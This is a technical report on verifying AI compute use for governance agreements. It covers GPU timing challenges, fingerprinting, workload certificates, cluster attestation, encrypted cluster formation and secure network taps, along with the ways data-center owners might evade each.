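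### Timed challenges for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier can learn from timing in four settings, including one where the owner controls everything:

| Host | GPU | What the verifier can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Only the answers to challenges and how long they take |
| Has an enclave | Untrusted | The enclave can create challenges and record the answers, but the GPU may misreport its activity |
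| Has an enclave | In confidential computing mode | The channel between them is secure, but it does not provide a reliable account of how much the GPU was used |
| Tamper-resistant or locked to approved boot software | Untrusted | The host can send challenges and time the answers itself |

They designed four challenges. Each uses a different part of the GPU, so that other work on that part delays the answer.

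| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target value | Slower on a T4 GPU with a language model running, and slower still with a larger model |
| Sequential puzzle | Square a large number again and again, where each step needs the previous result | Much more regular times than the hash puzzle, with delays when a language model was running |
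| Matrix multiplication | Multiply random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Longer delays on an H100 with larger language models |
| Memory residency | Hash 60 gigabytes of random data stored in the GPU's memory | More than 350 milliseconds slower on an H100 if the data was in the host's memory instead |

The hash puzzle is slow to give a clear result because its solving time depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average over n puzzles has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. To detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors, the verifier would need about 400 puzzles. It would need far fewer sequential puzzles because their solving times vary less.

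Matrix multiplication is useful because it occupies the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the whole calculation. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

A wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one such test, so it has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five. Each test takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying the matrices in the ordinary way takes n³. With n = 32,768, the ordinary method takes roughly 2,200 times as much work as five tests. The verifier has to allow for small rounding differences.

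These challenges compete with the owner's legitimate work. In a ten-minute test, the three computing challenges ran continuously, which increased power use and slowed the language models. The memory test avoids most of this overhead because it runs only briefly, at random times up to two minutes apart.

The memory test has a different drawback, which is that it fills most of the GPU's memory. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, the random data leaves only 20 free. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large for that space, some of the random data moved to the host's memory and the delay was easy to see. A permitted model of that size would cause the same delay. The test is therefore better suited to GPUs that the owner has declared idle than to GPUs in normal use. For a busy GPU, the verifier would have to use less random data, which would also leave more space for undeclared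 work.

None of these challenges can identify whether a delay came from training, inference or other work, such as a weather simulation. Monfared and colleagues also give no alarm thresholds or error rates, so a verifier could not yet judge how much weight to give a slow answer as evidence. They describe the measurements as indicators that could support other methods, not as proof.

An owner might also send the challenge to a different GPU. The researchers partly address this with small rounding errors, which differ between GPU models because the models calculate in slightly different ways. A verifier could use these errors to detect an answer from the wrong model, but not one from a second H100. Their threat model explicitly allows identical GPUs as substitutes. A verifier who wants to know what one particular GPU is doing cannot allow this, because the owner could use an identical spare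 to answer challenges while the declared GPU did forbidden work.

### Telling identical GPUs apart

Manufacturing differences can identify a GPU, just as they can identify a PUF seal. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) measure these differences with a program that makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The value each unit reads shows its place in the order of arrival, which differs from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times.

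The verifier also sends a random number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each waits before racing. Different seeds produce different fingerprints, so the owner cannot meet a new challenge by resending an old fingerprint. The verifier has to record the GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds before the owner receives the GPU. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the new fingerprint with the recorded ones.

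The researchers tested 24 H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so registration could be slow. One check per hour for a year requires 8,760 unused seeds. Recording each of them eight times would take

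8,760 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 56 hours

for every GPU. The verifier could reduce this by checking less often or recording fewer runs per seed.

A fingerprint has no stored key for the owner to steal, but the owner might be able to model the chip and predict its answers. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as GPUs age, change temperature or move between sites. A test of 24 GPUs is also too small to show how often two fingerprints would be confused in a cluster of 100,000.

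*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures internal delays more directly. Its program times how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory to produce a map of delays. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The map also helps identify the GPU's model. The B200, for example, consists of two connected chips, and reading across the connection takes about 30 cycles (15.5 nanoseconds) longer.

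Alpay and Alpay separated the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products. They rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They designed the method for customers who run their own program on a rented GPU. An owner who controls all the software could save the map and resend it later, since it barely changes between checks. Tee and Happel's seeds are a defense against this kind of replay.

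### Why timing checks weaken with distance

A response time includes the computation on the GPU and the journey of the messages in both directions. Both vary from one check to the next. If the owner relays a challenge to another GPU, the verifier can detect it from timing only if

time added by the relay > normal variation in the response time.

Ivanov and colleagues give the delay of the PCIe link as about 500 nanoseconds, so a message from a trusted host inside the server and its reply take about 1 microsecond. For a verifier in a city 100 kilometers away, the round trip takes at least 1 millisecond, or 1,000 microseconds, because light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. In this example, each delay varies by 10%, and the owner relays the challenge to a GPU in the next room, which adds 2 microseconds for the cable and equipment.

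| | Trusted host in the server | Verifier 100 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round trip | 1 microsecond | 1,000 microseconds |
| Normal variation | 0.1 microseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Time added by the relay | 2 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
| Added time compared with the variation | 20 times larger | 50 times smaller |

The host in the server could detect the relay, but the distant verifier could not. Repeating the measurement would help the verifier only if the network's average delay stayed constant to within 2 microseconds, and the owner controls part of that network.

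The table leaves out the GPU's computing time, which makes the task harder even for the local host. In the SAGE experiment, the time limit was 2.3 milliseconds above the average. A relay to an equally fast GPU up to about 230 kilometers away would fit within that margin. Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend shortening the calculation until the margin is smaller than the network delay. If the variation shrank in proportion, a calculation 1,000 times shorter would reduce the distance to about 230 meters, which would rule out a GPU in another city but not one in the next room. The time needed to start a program on a GPU also varies slightly, which limits how far the verifier can shorten the calculation.

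Fingerprints have the same problem when the verifier uses them to check a GPU's location. A 1% variation in Tee and Happel's 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. The owner could gain a similar margin by running the GPU 1% faster. The fingerprint might still prove which GPU answered, but the timing would be weak evidence of its location.

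A faster substitute GPU can also make up for the delay of relaying the puzzle to a distant site. If a newer GPU finished SAGE's calculation in 10% less time, it would save 49 milliseconds, enough for a relay to a site almost 5,000 kilometers away. A verifier who uses timed puzzles therefore also needs a way to identify the GPU's model.

Checks tolerate distance much better when right and wrong answers differ greatly in response time. The memory test's gap of 350 milliseconds is longer than the round trip between most places on Earth, and Monfared and colleagues could still see it when they ran the test remotely. But passing the test shows only that the random data was in the memory of some suitable GPU. If the owner copied the data to an identical GPU 100 kilometers farther away, the relay would add about 1 millisecond and the response would still look normal.

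Timing from a distance can at least set an outer limit on where the responding device is. Alpay and Alpay use the formula

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

The shortest round trip between a measuring station and a rented B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 kilometers of that station. Combined measurements from 168 stations placed it within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. An owner can add delay to make a GPU seem farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

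A limit of 44 kilometers can help to show that a GPU is in the right country, but not that it is still in the declared server or even the same building. To show that, the verifier needs a trusted timer within a few meters of the GPU, such as an enclave on the host or a sealed device that inspectors have installed. Timing checks therefore reduce how much the verifier must trust the GPU, but those that could detect rewiring within a building still depend on trusted hardware inside it.

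## Proving which GPUs belong to a cluster

An enclave and seals can account for one server, but a large training run uses thousands. The verifier has to know which servers worked together, because a rule such as the 10^26 threshold applies to a whole run. Suppose 100,000 GPUs train one model for a month and perform 10^26 operations. If the owner reports this as ten separate runs on 10,000 GPUs each, every run appears to use only 10^25 operations, even though the activity figures from each server could be accurate.

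To prove which GPUs belong to a cluster, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which are signed records of which code ran, on which data and with which other chips. The CPUs and AI chips in the cluster would all need secure boot and tamper evidence.

### Making a workload certificate

1. The prover loads a program and declares, in a fixed format, whether it is for training or inference. The declaration also says which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's parameters, the training data and the users' data.
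2. The system software, which secure boot keeps in place, compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the cluster. In training, for example, the declared parameters should take part in the regular exchanges where GPUs combine their results, and should be the main output at the end.
3. The software checks that the model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
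4. The software signs the result. Alternatively, it signs a log that the verifier checks later, in an enclave or on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

The verifier could also run its own tests in an enclave without fully disclosing them to the prover. Limiting the output to a few bits would keep the tests from leaking the prover's secrets.

Comparing the declaration with the real computation is difficult because the software can't simply treat the cluster's inputs as training data and its outputs as the trained model. An owner could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues list this check as an open research problem, so workload certificates are still only a proposal.

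### Finding a missing certificate

An owner could hand over the certificates for permitted runs and delete the one for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to prevent this, which a verifier could combine:

| Method | What the chip or its software does | What happens if the owner hides a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Keeps a permanent count of its certificates, for example in fuses | The signed count is higher than the number the verifier received |
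| Powered memory | Keeps its certificates in memory, along with a password from the verifier | The chip still holds the certificate, and cutting the power to erase it also erases the password |
| Compute accounting | Records the GPU-hours behind each certificate | The certificates don't add up to the GPUs' total working time |
| Offline licensing | Periodically sends out its certificates and waits for a confirmation of receipt | The chip limits its own functions |

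For example, 1,024 GPUs running for a 30-day month provide 737,280 GPU-hours. If the certificates account for 690,000, the owner has to explain the other 47,280, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^22 operations. This method requires the verifier to know how many GPUs the owner has. It also works best if the owner claims to have kept them busy almost all the time, because otherwise the owner can easily say the GPUs were idle during the missing hours.

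All four methods work remotely, but three depend on the certificate software running without interruption. If the owner boots different firmware for the forbidden run, the chip makes no certificate for that run, so its count of certificates stays correct. Compute accounting could still reveal the missing hours.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware was always present. A firmware update could remove the option to switch off secure boot, but hardware makers who have tried this left flaws that attackers could exploit. The verifier could query the chip at random times and require a quick attestation, or compare its records with readings from an electricity meter.

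A chip could also contain a counter that goes up by one every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The counter must be large enough not to return to zero. At 2 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, and a 64-bit counter after about 290 years.

### Chips that keep no records

Even a complete set of certificates omits any chip that lacks the certificate software. Such a chip could be an unapproved CPU that sends unlogged instructions to an approved GPU, or an unapproved GPU that exchanges data with an approved one.

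Baker and colleagues offer two remedies. Each chip could require every other chip in its cluster to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that it runs the same software. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, so that the verifier notices any addition or omission. The list is useless if that CPU is itself unapproved, so the GPUs would also need to check their host. NVIDIA's GPUs currently prove their identity to the host's enclave but receive no proof in return.

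Both remedies establish only who is connected when the cluster starts, so the chips also need a way to confirm that each connection lasts. Baker and colleagues name four:

| Method | How it works | Does it work remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Only the two approved chips hold the key to their link | Yes |
| Occasional challenges | Each chip asks the other to prove its identity again at unpredictable times | Yes, but the owner can use the link differently between challenges |
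| Electronic measurements | A device looks for changes in a chip's or link's physical behavior | Yes, if an attested device takes and signs the measurements |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Cameras show whether anyone has touched the machines or cables | Partly, because inspectors must install the cameras and check them for tampering |

Encryption gives the most complete protection. If a chip accepts only data encrypted by its approved partners, an owner who plugs the chip's cable into another machine only breaks the link. Every port on the chip has to work this way, because a single unencrypted port would be enough to let in undeclared instructions.

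Challenges require fewer resources but leave gaps. If they arrive at random, once an hour on average, an owner who connects a different chip for ten minutes has about an 85% chance of avoiding one. The chance of avoiding every challenge over twenty such attempts is about 4%. But the owner could also keep the approved chip running elsewhere and forward the challenges to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a related shortcut for devices that are too slow to encrypt all their traffic, which is to authenticate a pseudorandom sample of it.

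Baker and colleagues don't specify which electronic measurements they mean. Alpay and Alpay's timing maps would not be enough, because they describe the inside of a chip and not its cables. Alpay and Alpay consider hardware attestation stronger where a GPU supports it.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The chips could also enforce a limit on the size of their cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe two schemes for this.

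A fixed set is a group of AI chips assembled into a pod, with each chip authorized to connect only to the others. Data moves at full speed inside the pod, but the links to the outside are slow. The chips test for changed firmware and added chips, and stop working if they detect either.

An adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can connect to, without anyone choosing the cluster's members in advance. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the cap. Chips periodically look up the cap and close connections if it has fallen.

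A cap on each chip's direct partners does not limit the size of the cluster. In a ring, every chip has only two partners, but the ring can contain any number of chips. The authority would therefore need to know the full pattern of connections, or the chips would have to count their indirect partners too.

A fixed set's slow links to the outside are a stronger barrier, at least for ordinary training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one round of updates is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 2 seconds over an 800-gigabit link but almost 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit link. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, often every few seconds, so the slower link would make it too slow to be practical. A method that exchanged updates only a few times a day would lose little time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that progress in such decentralized training could let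 an owner combine many small pods into one large run.

An owner might also get around either scheme by compromising a few devices and using them as bridges between pods. When each pod trains on different data, only the averaged updates have to pass between pods, so the owner wouldn't need to tamper with every chip. The owner could also send data over PCIe to the host CPU and from there to other AI chips, though this would slow down training.

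O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a high-performance AI chip, so that whoever controls the decryption keys controls which chips can work together. In 2025, they thought this would probably need new encryption hardware for NVLink. Blackwell GPUs can now encrypt their NVLink traffic within a server.

### FlexHEG's encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne give a detailed protocol for distributing these keys. It uses FlexHEG's guarantee processors, the small auditable computers that sit between GPUs and the outside world.

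1. The owner declares a graph of the cluster, which lists every device by its ID and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it has to send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table stored locally or from an outside governance service that must first approve the connections.
4. It generates a random session key for encrypting everything it sends.
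5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the copies.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key, check the approval if the rules require one, and use the key to read the sender's data.

The choice in step 3, between the governance service and local tables, matters most to a verifier. The governance service can give the verifier a record of every cluster before it starts work, and can set limits on time or bandwidth. If the guarantee processors use local tables instead, they still keep unknown GPUs out, but nobody outside learns how large the cluster is. The chip maker would normally supply the table, though rivals could instead each publish their own and compare them.

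Each device uses one session key for all its recipients because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But every recipient then holds the sender's key, so an attacker who breaks into one device can read the traffic of every device that sends data to it and forge messages from those devices. To reduce the risk of forgery, Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients don't have.

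Some network switches add up the GPUs' results as they pass through. These switches have to read the data, so they would need their own guarantee processors, unlike switches that only forward encrypted data.

### Replacing one of 128 servers

In a simplified example, a cluster has 128 servers with eight GPUs each. Each server has one guarantee processor and sends data to all the others. Server 57 fails during a training run, and the owner replaces it with server 129.

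| Key or record | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Register of devices | The verifier removes the identity keys of server 57's CPUs, GPUs and network cards, and adds those of server 129 |
| Declared graph | The owner replaces 254 connections: 127 from server 57 and 127 to it |
| Approval | The governance service cancels the old approval and issues a new one |
| Server 129's session key | Server 129 generates a key and sends it to the 127 others |
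| The other 127 session keys | Each server generates a new key, because server 57 had the old one |
| Workload certificate | The software closes the old certificate at the last saved copy of the model, and starts a new one that lists server 129 |

Replacing every session key is worth the extra work because the verifier can't be sure that server 57 really failed. If it still works, the owner could use the old keys to read or forge the cluster's traffic. Replacing every key takes 128 × 127 = 16,256 encrypted copies, compared with 254 if the remaining servers kept their old keys and only exchanged keys with server 129.

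Server 57 would need a new session key even after a simple restart. The protocol's encryption method, AES-GCM, requires a different number for each message encrypted under the same key. A server that resumed with its old key and started counting from zero would repeat numbers, which could allow an attacker to work out the key.

The swap also leaves idle time unaccounted for. If the whole cluster is idle for six hours, the certificates will be 6,144 GPU-hours short. The verifier then needs evidence that the GPUs were idle, or has to count those hours toward the owner's allowance for unobserved time.

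Under an adjustable cap of 128 servers, a 129th server could join as soon as the others stopped counting one of the original 128. A fixed set makes replacing a server harder because its members are supposed to be permanent. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can securely update the list of members so that an owner can replace broken chips.

At the repair rate assumed earlier, this cluster would need about one repair a week. Larger clusters need repairs more often, and each repair involves more keys. If all 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs exchanged data directly, replacing every key would require 156 million encrypted copies each time. Petrie and Aarne note that a central approval service would reduce this work.

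### Why no single device sees the whole cluster

When a host starts, it finds the devices on its own PCIe links and can query each one for its identity. It can detect only addresses and packets beyond its network card, and the owner assigns the addresses. Network cards and switches likewise receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

Cluster management software can show an operator the whole layout, but the owner runs that software. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether a regulator could rely on it without giving owners easy ways to cheat. Data centers also use different network layouts and equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

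A verifier could try to map the cluster from local reports. Each device would sign a list of its neighbors, and the verifier would check that both ends of each link agree. The map would be incomplete wherever a device couldn't attest. For instance, a 64-port switch that couldn't attest might connect 63 declared servers and one undeclared server. The reports would also have to describe the same moment, or the owner could move a cable after one end had reported and before the other did.

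*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions another approach, which is to set a computing puzzle so large that only many chips in the same place could solve it in time. Solving it in time would be evidence that enough chips were close together, but it would not identify the chips or rule out additional ones.

The problem was still open in 2026. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed as a challenge how to bind separate components into one trusted system and prevent relay and substitution attacks. They also reported inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

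### What rack-scale systems have added

Progress so far has gone furthest within single machines, which have grown from eight GPUs to 72. On Hopper servers, Protected PCIe mode places eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in one confidential virtual machine, according to NVIDIA. The company's checking tool counts the GPUs and switches and attests each one. It then runs a topology check to confirm that they are connected as expected, according to NVIDIA's documentation. A verifier would want a similar check for a whole cluster.

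Blackwell servers are more flexible, which creates a new gap in attestation. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a server with eight B300 GPUs that the host can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Each group belongs to a separate confidential virtual machine, but all the groups share the NVLink switches. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the groups. Someone inside a virtual machine can attest the CPU and GPUs, but cannot verify Fabric Manager, its settings or the routes programmed into the switches. A prover that owns the cluster would control all three.

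NVIDIA's Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, but their Grace CPUs do not support confidential computing, so a monitor on the host would have no CPU enclave. The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has Vera CPUs that do support it. NVIDIA describes the new rack as a single trusted execution environment covering all its CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. The rack encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs and to other devices. Customers can remotely check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running program against reference values from NVIDIA. Vera Rubin has entered production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

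A verifier has fewer connections to prove when the attested units are larger. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,400 units if each rack is attested as a whole, compared with 12,500 if each eight-GPU server is attested separately.

The rack's design also makes its membership easier to change, because technicians can replace trays of processors or NVLink switches while the rack keeps working and the software routes traffic around the missing part. Yet NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". A verifier would need to confirm that a new tray receives no keys until it passes attestation, and that every replacement appears in the records.

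Nertney and Gilson's talk also covered an NVIDIA system for confidential computing across several machines, so attestation may eventually extend beyond the rack. Until it does, the verifier needs separate evidence about the cables that connect the 1,400 racks to each other and to the outside world.

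## Trusted devices at the edge of the cluster

A verifier who can't prove how the racks in a data center are connected could instead monitor every cable that leaves the building. Rewiring inside the building then matters less, because an owner who trains a forbidden model there still has to get the result out. Two linked designs from 2026 take this approach. Cankaya's overview describes a complete verification system built around network taps, and Cankaya and colleagues specify one of these taps, the Secure Gateway Device, in detail. Neither design depends on reports from the GPUs, the host or an enclave.

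### Following one request through the system

Suppose that a customer sends a question to a language model running on a pod, here a few hundred GPUs that the verifier monitors as one unit. Every link between the pod and the outside world passes through a tap. In Cankaya's design, the request then goes through these steps:

1. The question reaches the pod over the frontend network, and the answer returns the same way. The tap receives both, mixed with logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.
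2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It adds no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide information in their last digits. The prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that splits in two, so both parties receive the same hashes.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
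5. The prover stores the traffic, or enough information to regenerate it, and writes a manifest that lists what each range of hashes contains.
6. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
7. The prover delivers the matching traffic, manifest entries and technical details to an isolated room inside its own data center.
8. Computers belonging to each party check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the model to see whether the question produces the recorded answer.
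9. The same computers check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
10. If all the computers reach the same result, it leaves the room over a link that both parties can monitor.

The verifier never receives the question or the answer. If nothing is wrong, it learns only that the challenged hashes passed.

The groups of packets don't line up with individual requests. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which the tap hashes 150 packets at a time, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover has to rerun both requests to reproduce that hash.

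A challenge can fail in three ways:

| What happens in the room | What follows |
|---|---|
| The traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash | The prover has failed the challenge |
| The rerun produces a different answer | The parties investigate whether the prover's details were false, the equipment failed or the pod was doing other work |
| The parties' computers disagree | No result leaves the room, and the parties investigate |

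A small sample can be enough to detect false records. If 0.1% of all records are false, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the cluster is. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the work is the output of 100 GPUs, which could perform just over 1% of 10^26 operations in a year.

The rerun has to match the original exactly, which is difficult because GPUs round off their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and sometimes the next word the model produces. Cankaya would have the prover record everything that affects the order: the type of GPU, the AI model's exact parameters, the way the GPUs divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment.

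If the verifier tolerated small differences instead, the owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing checks leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the owner controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak left in the design. It may be possible to close it, since the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

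### Splitters, one-way links and cross-checked outputs

Both parties have to trust a few optical parts that control where data can go, but they do not have to trust each other's computers. The optical parts contain no chips, so inspectors from either side can examine them or take them to a laboratory.

The simplest device is an optical splitter, which sends a copy of the light in one fiber down a second fiber. One common type is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. Cankaya suggests giving the sending end a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end a detector but no laser. The prover can also place splitters on the link to watch for any signal going the wrong way.

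Splitters allow each party to check the other's devices. For example, the verifier supplies the tap, and the prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends out. A malicious tap could still send correct hashes while hiding a message in their timing or in slight changes to the light. The prover therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a different time. This device could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the verifier's tap for comparison.

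The isolated room works in a similar way. It contains at least three small clusters with different suppliers and software, chosen by the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster receives the same inputs, and no result leaves until their outputs match. One party's malicious computer could leak a single bit by giving a wrong answer to block the result, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of such failures.

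Rerunning a large model requires fast GPUs, which are too complex for any party to secure fully. Cankaya proposes pairing each party's GPUs with a much simpler computer that the party trusts. The simple computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the GPU's result itself, so a compromised GPU can't fake a match because it never receives the answer it would need to copy.

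Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. They let a prover show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. But they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device taps outside traffic where it enters the data center, just after a gateway has decrypted it. The device hashes the packets' contents and changes their headers and timing, which the owner could otherwise use to send hidden messages.

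A packet's header contains addresses and other technical fields, some of which the sender can choose freely. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a sender uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections per second, this would carry about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The device replaces such fields with random numbers and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right program.

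If either party chose the random numbers, it could hide its own messages in them, so the two parties generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device commits to a secret number before either reveals one, then combines the two numbers bit by bit. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither party can steer the result, because neither can change its number after learning the other's.

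The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in their timing. The owner could still fake hardware failures, cutting off an answer at a point that encodes a message. At the normal failure rate for 200,000 GPUs, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The hashes need some protection too. If each one covered a single token, the verifier could identify it by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and looking for a match. Hashing 100 packets together makes the number of combinations far too large to search.

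The prover has to store a lot of data. If 100,000 GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token, a year of traffic would fill about 1.26 million terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

They have not yet tested the design in hardware, though similar parts are already in use. The German stock exchange, for example, records its network traffic with 60 commercial devices of a related kind. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps at different points in a data center:

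| Where the taps go | What they capture | Estimated cost, compared with the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend links | Requests, answers, logins and instructions | Less than 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Models and training data as the GPUs load or save them | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical backend links | Random samples of the data that GPUs exchange during a computation | 0.2–1.5% |

Frontend taps are cheap because inference produces little traffic. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 H100s sends out less than 1 gigabit per second. Backend taps provide more direct evidence of what the GPUs are computing, but they miss traffic that stays inside a rack or pod. Racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72 connect their GPUs with copper cables, whose signals an optical splitter can't copy. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could take place in one pod without its traffic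 crossing a tap between pods.

### The argument against mutually trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that an attacker can hide a flaw where inspectors are unlikely to find it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some of its transistors. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably not reveal it.

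The precedent from nuclear arms control is discouraging. Researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust to inspect warheads, and according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." A more recent survey of chip manufacturing, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, likewise found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

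Rival governments may also distrust the companies that hold the keys used to authenticate an enclave's reports, and an open design such as Caliptra doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match.

The edge designs still use chips, but each party needs to trust only its own. The preferred chips for the taps are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Someone who tampers with an FPGA at the factory usually can't know what circuit it will later contain. This argument is strongest between states that can obtain their own trustworthy chips. A country that imports all its electronics would have to rely on an ally or on suppliers that are unlikely to collude.

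### The case for keeping on-chip checks

A flawed check can still be useful alongside others. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The first is security built into the AI chips, such as secure boot and confidential computing. Two more use external devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

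Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip features offer the most detailed view of what a chip does, and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Taps are easier to add to existing chips. Owners could probably evade either today, but evading both is harder. If each had an independent 20% chance of missing a violation, the chance that both would miss it would be 4%. Independence is plausible here, because a stolen attestation key doesn't help an owner get data past a tap.

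Privacy is another reason to keep enclaves. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use them for AI services. Before sending any data, a user's device checks an attestation to confirm that the provider can't read the conversation. An auditor could request the same attestation and check that the program also applies safety filters and keeps the required logs, without reading anyone's messages. AI companies would have a commercial reason to maintain much of this system, whereas they would install taps only to satisfy a verifier.

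Gloria Z also describes the limits of this approach and considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the most serious. Another limit is that an enclave's attestation covers only that enclave, so the owner's hypervisor could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same server. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, diverting 1% of the capacity would reach 10^24 operations in about four months. A tap could help expose the second virtual machine, because any results that machine sent out would not match the declared work.

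Enclaves and taps can also conflict. If the encryption keys for a pod's traffic exist only inside enclaves, the prover can't decrypt the traffic that the verifier challenges. Cankaya expects this problem to grow as NVIDIA extends confidential computing. An agreement that used both would have to require the enclaves to release old keys to the isolated room.

### What the tap needs from the building

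A tap is useless if data can leave some other way. A technician could copy a model onto a drive and carry it out, or a hidden transmitter could send it through the wall. The edge designs therefore replace trust in chips with guards, cameras and inspections, which Cankaya treats as a prerequisite. The system overview divides the work as follows:

| Monitored continuously | Inspected in random samples | Never trusted, even after inspection |
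|---|---|---|
| People who enter or leave, and the devices they handle inside | Splitters, data diodes and other optical parts that both parties rely on | Any chip-based device that the party relying on it did not make and assemble in its own country |
| Unusual radio or sound signals from the servers | The sensors that listen for such signals | Any software that the relying party did not write, unless a mathematical proof can show that it is correct |
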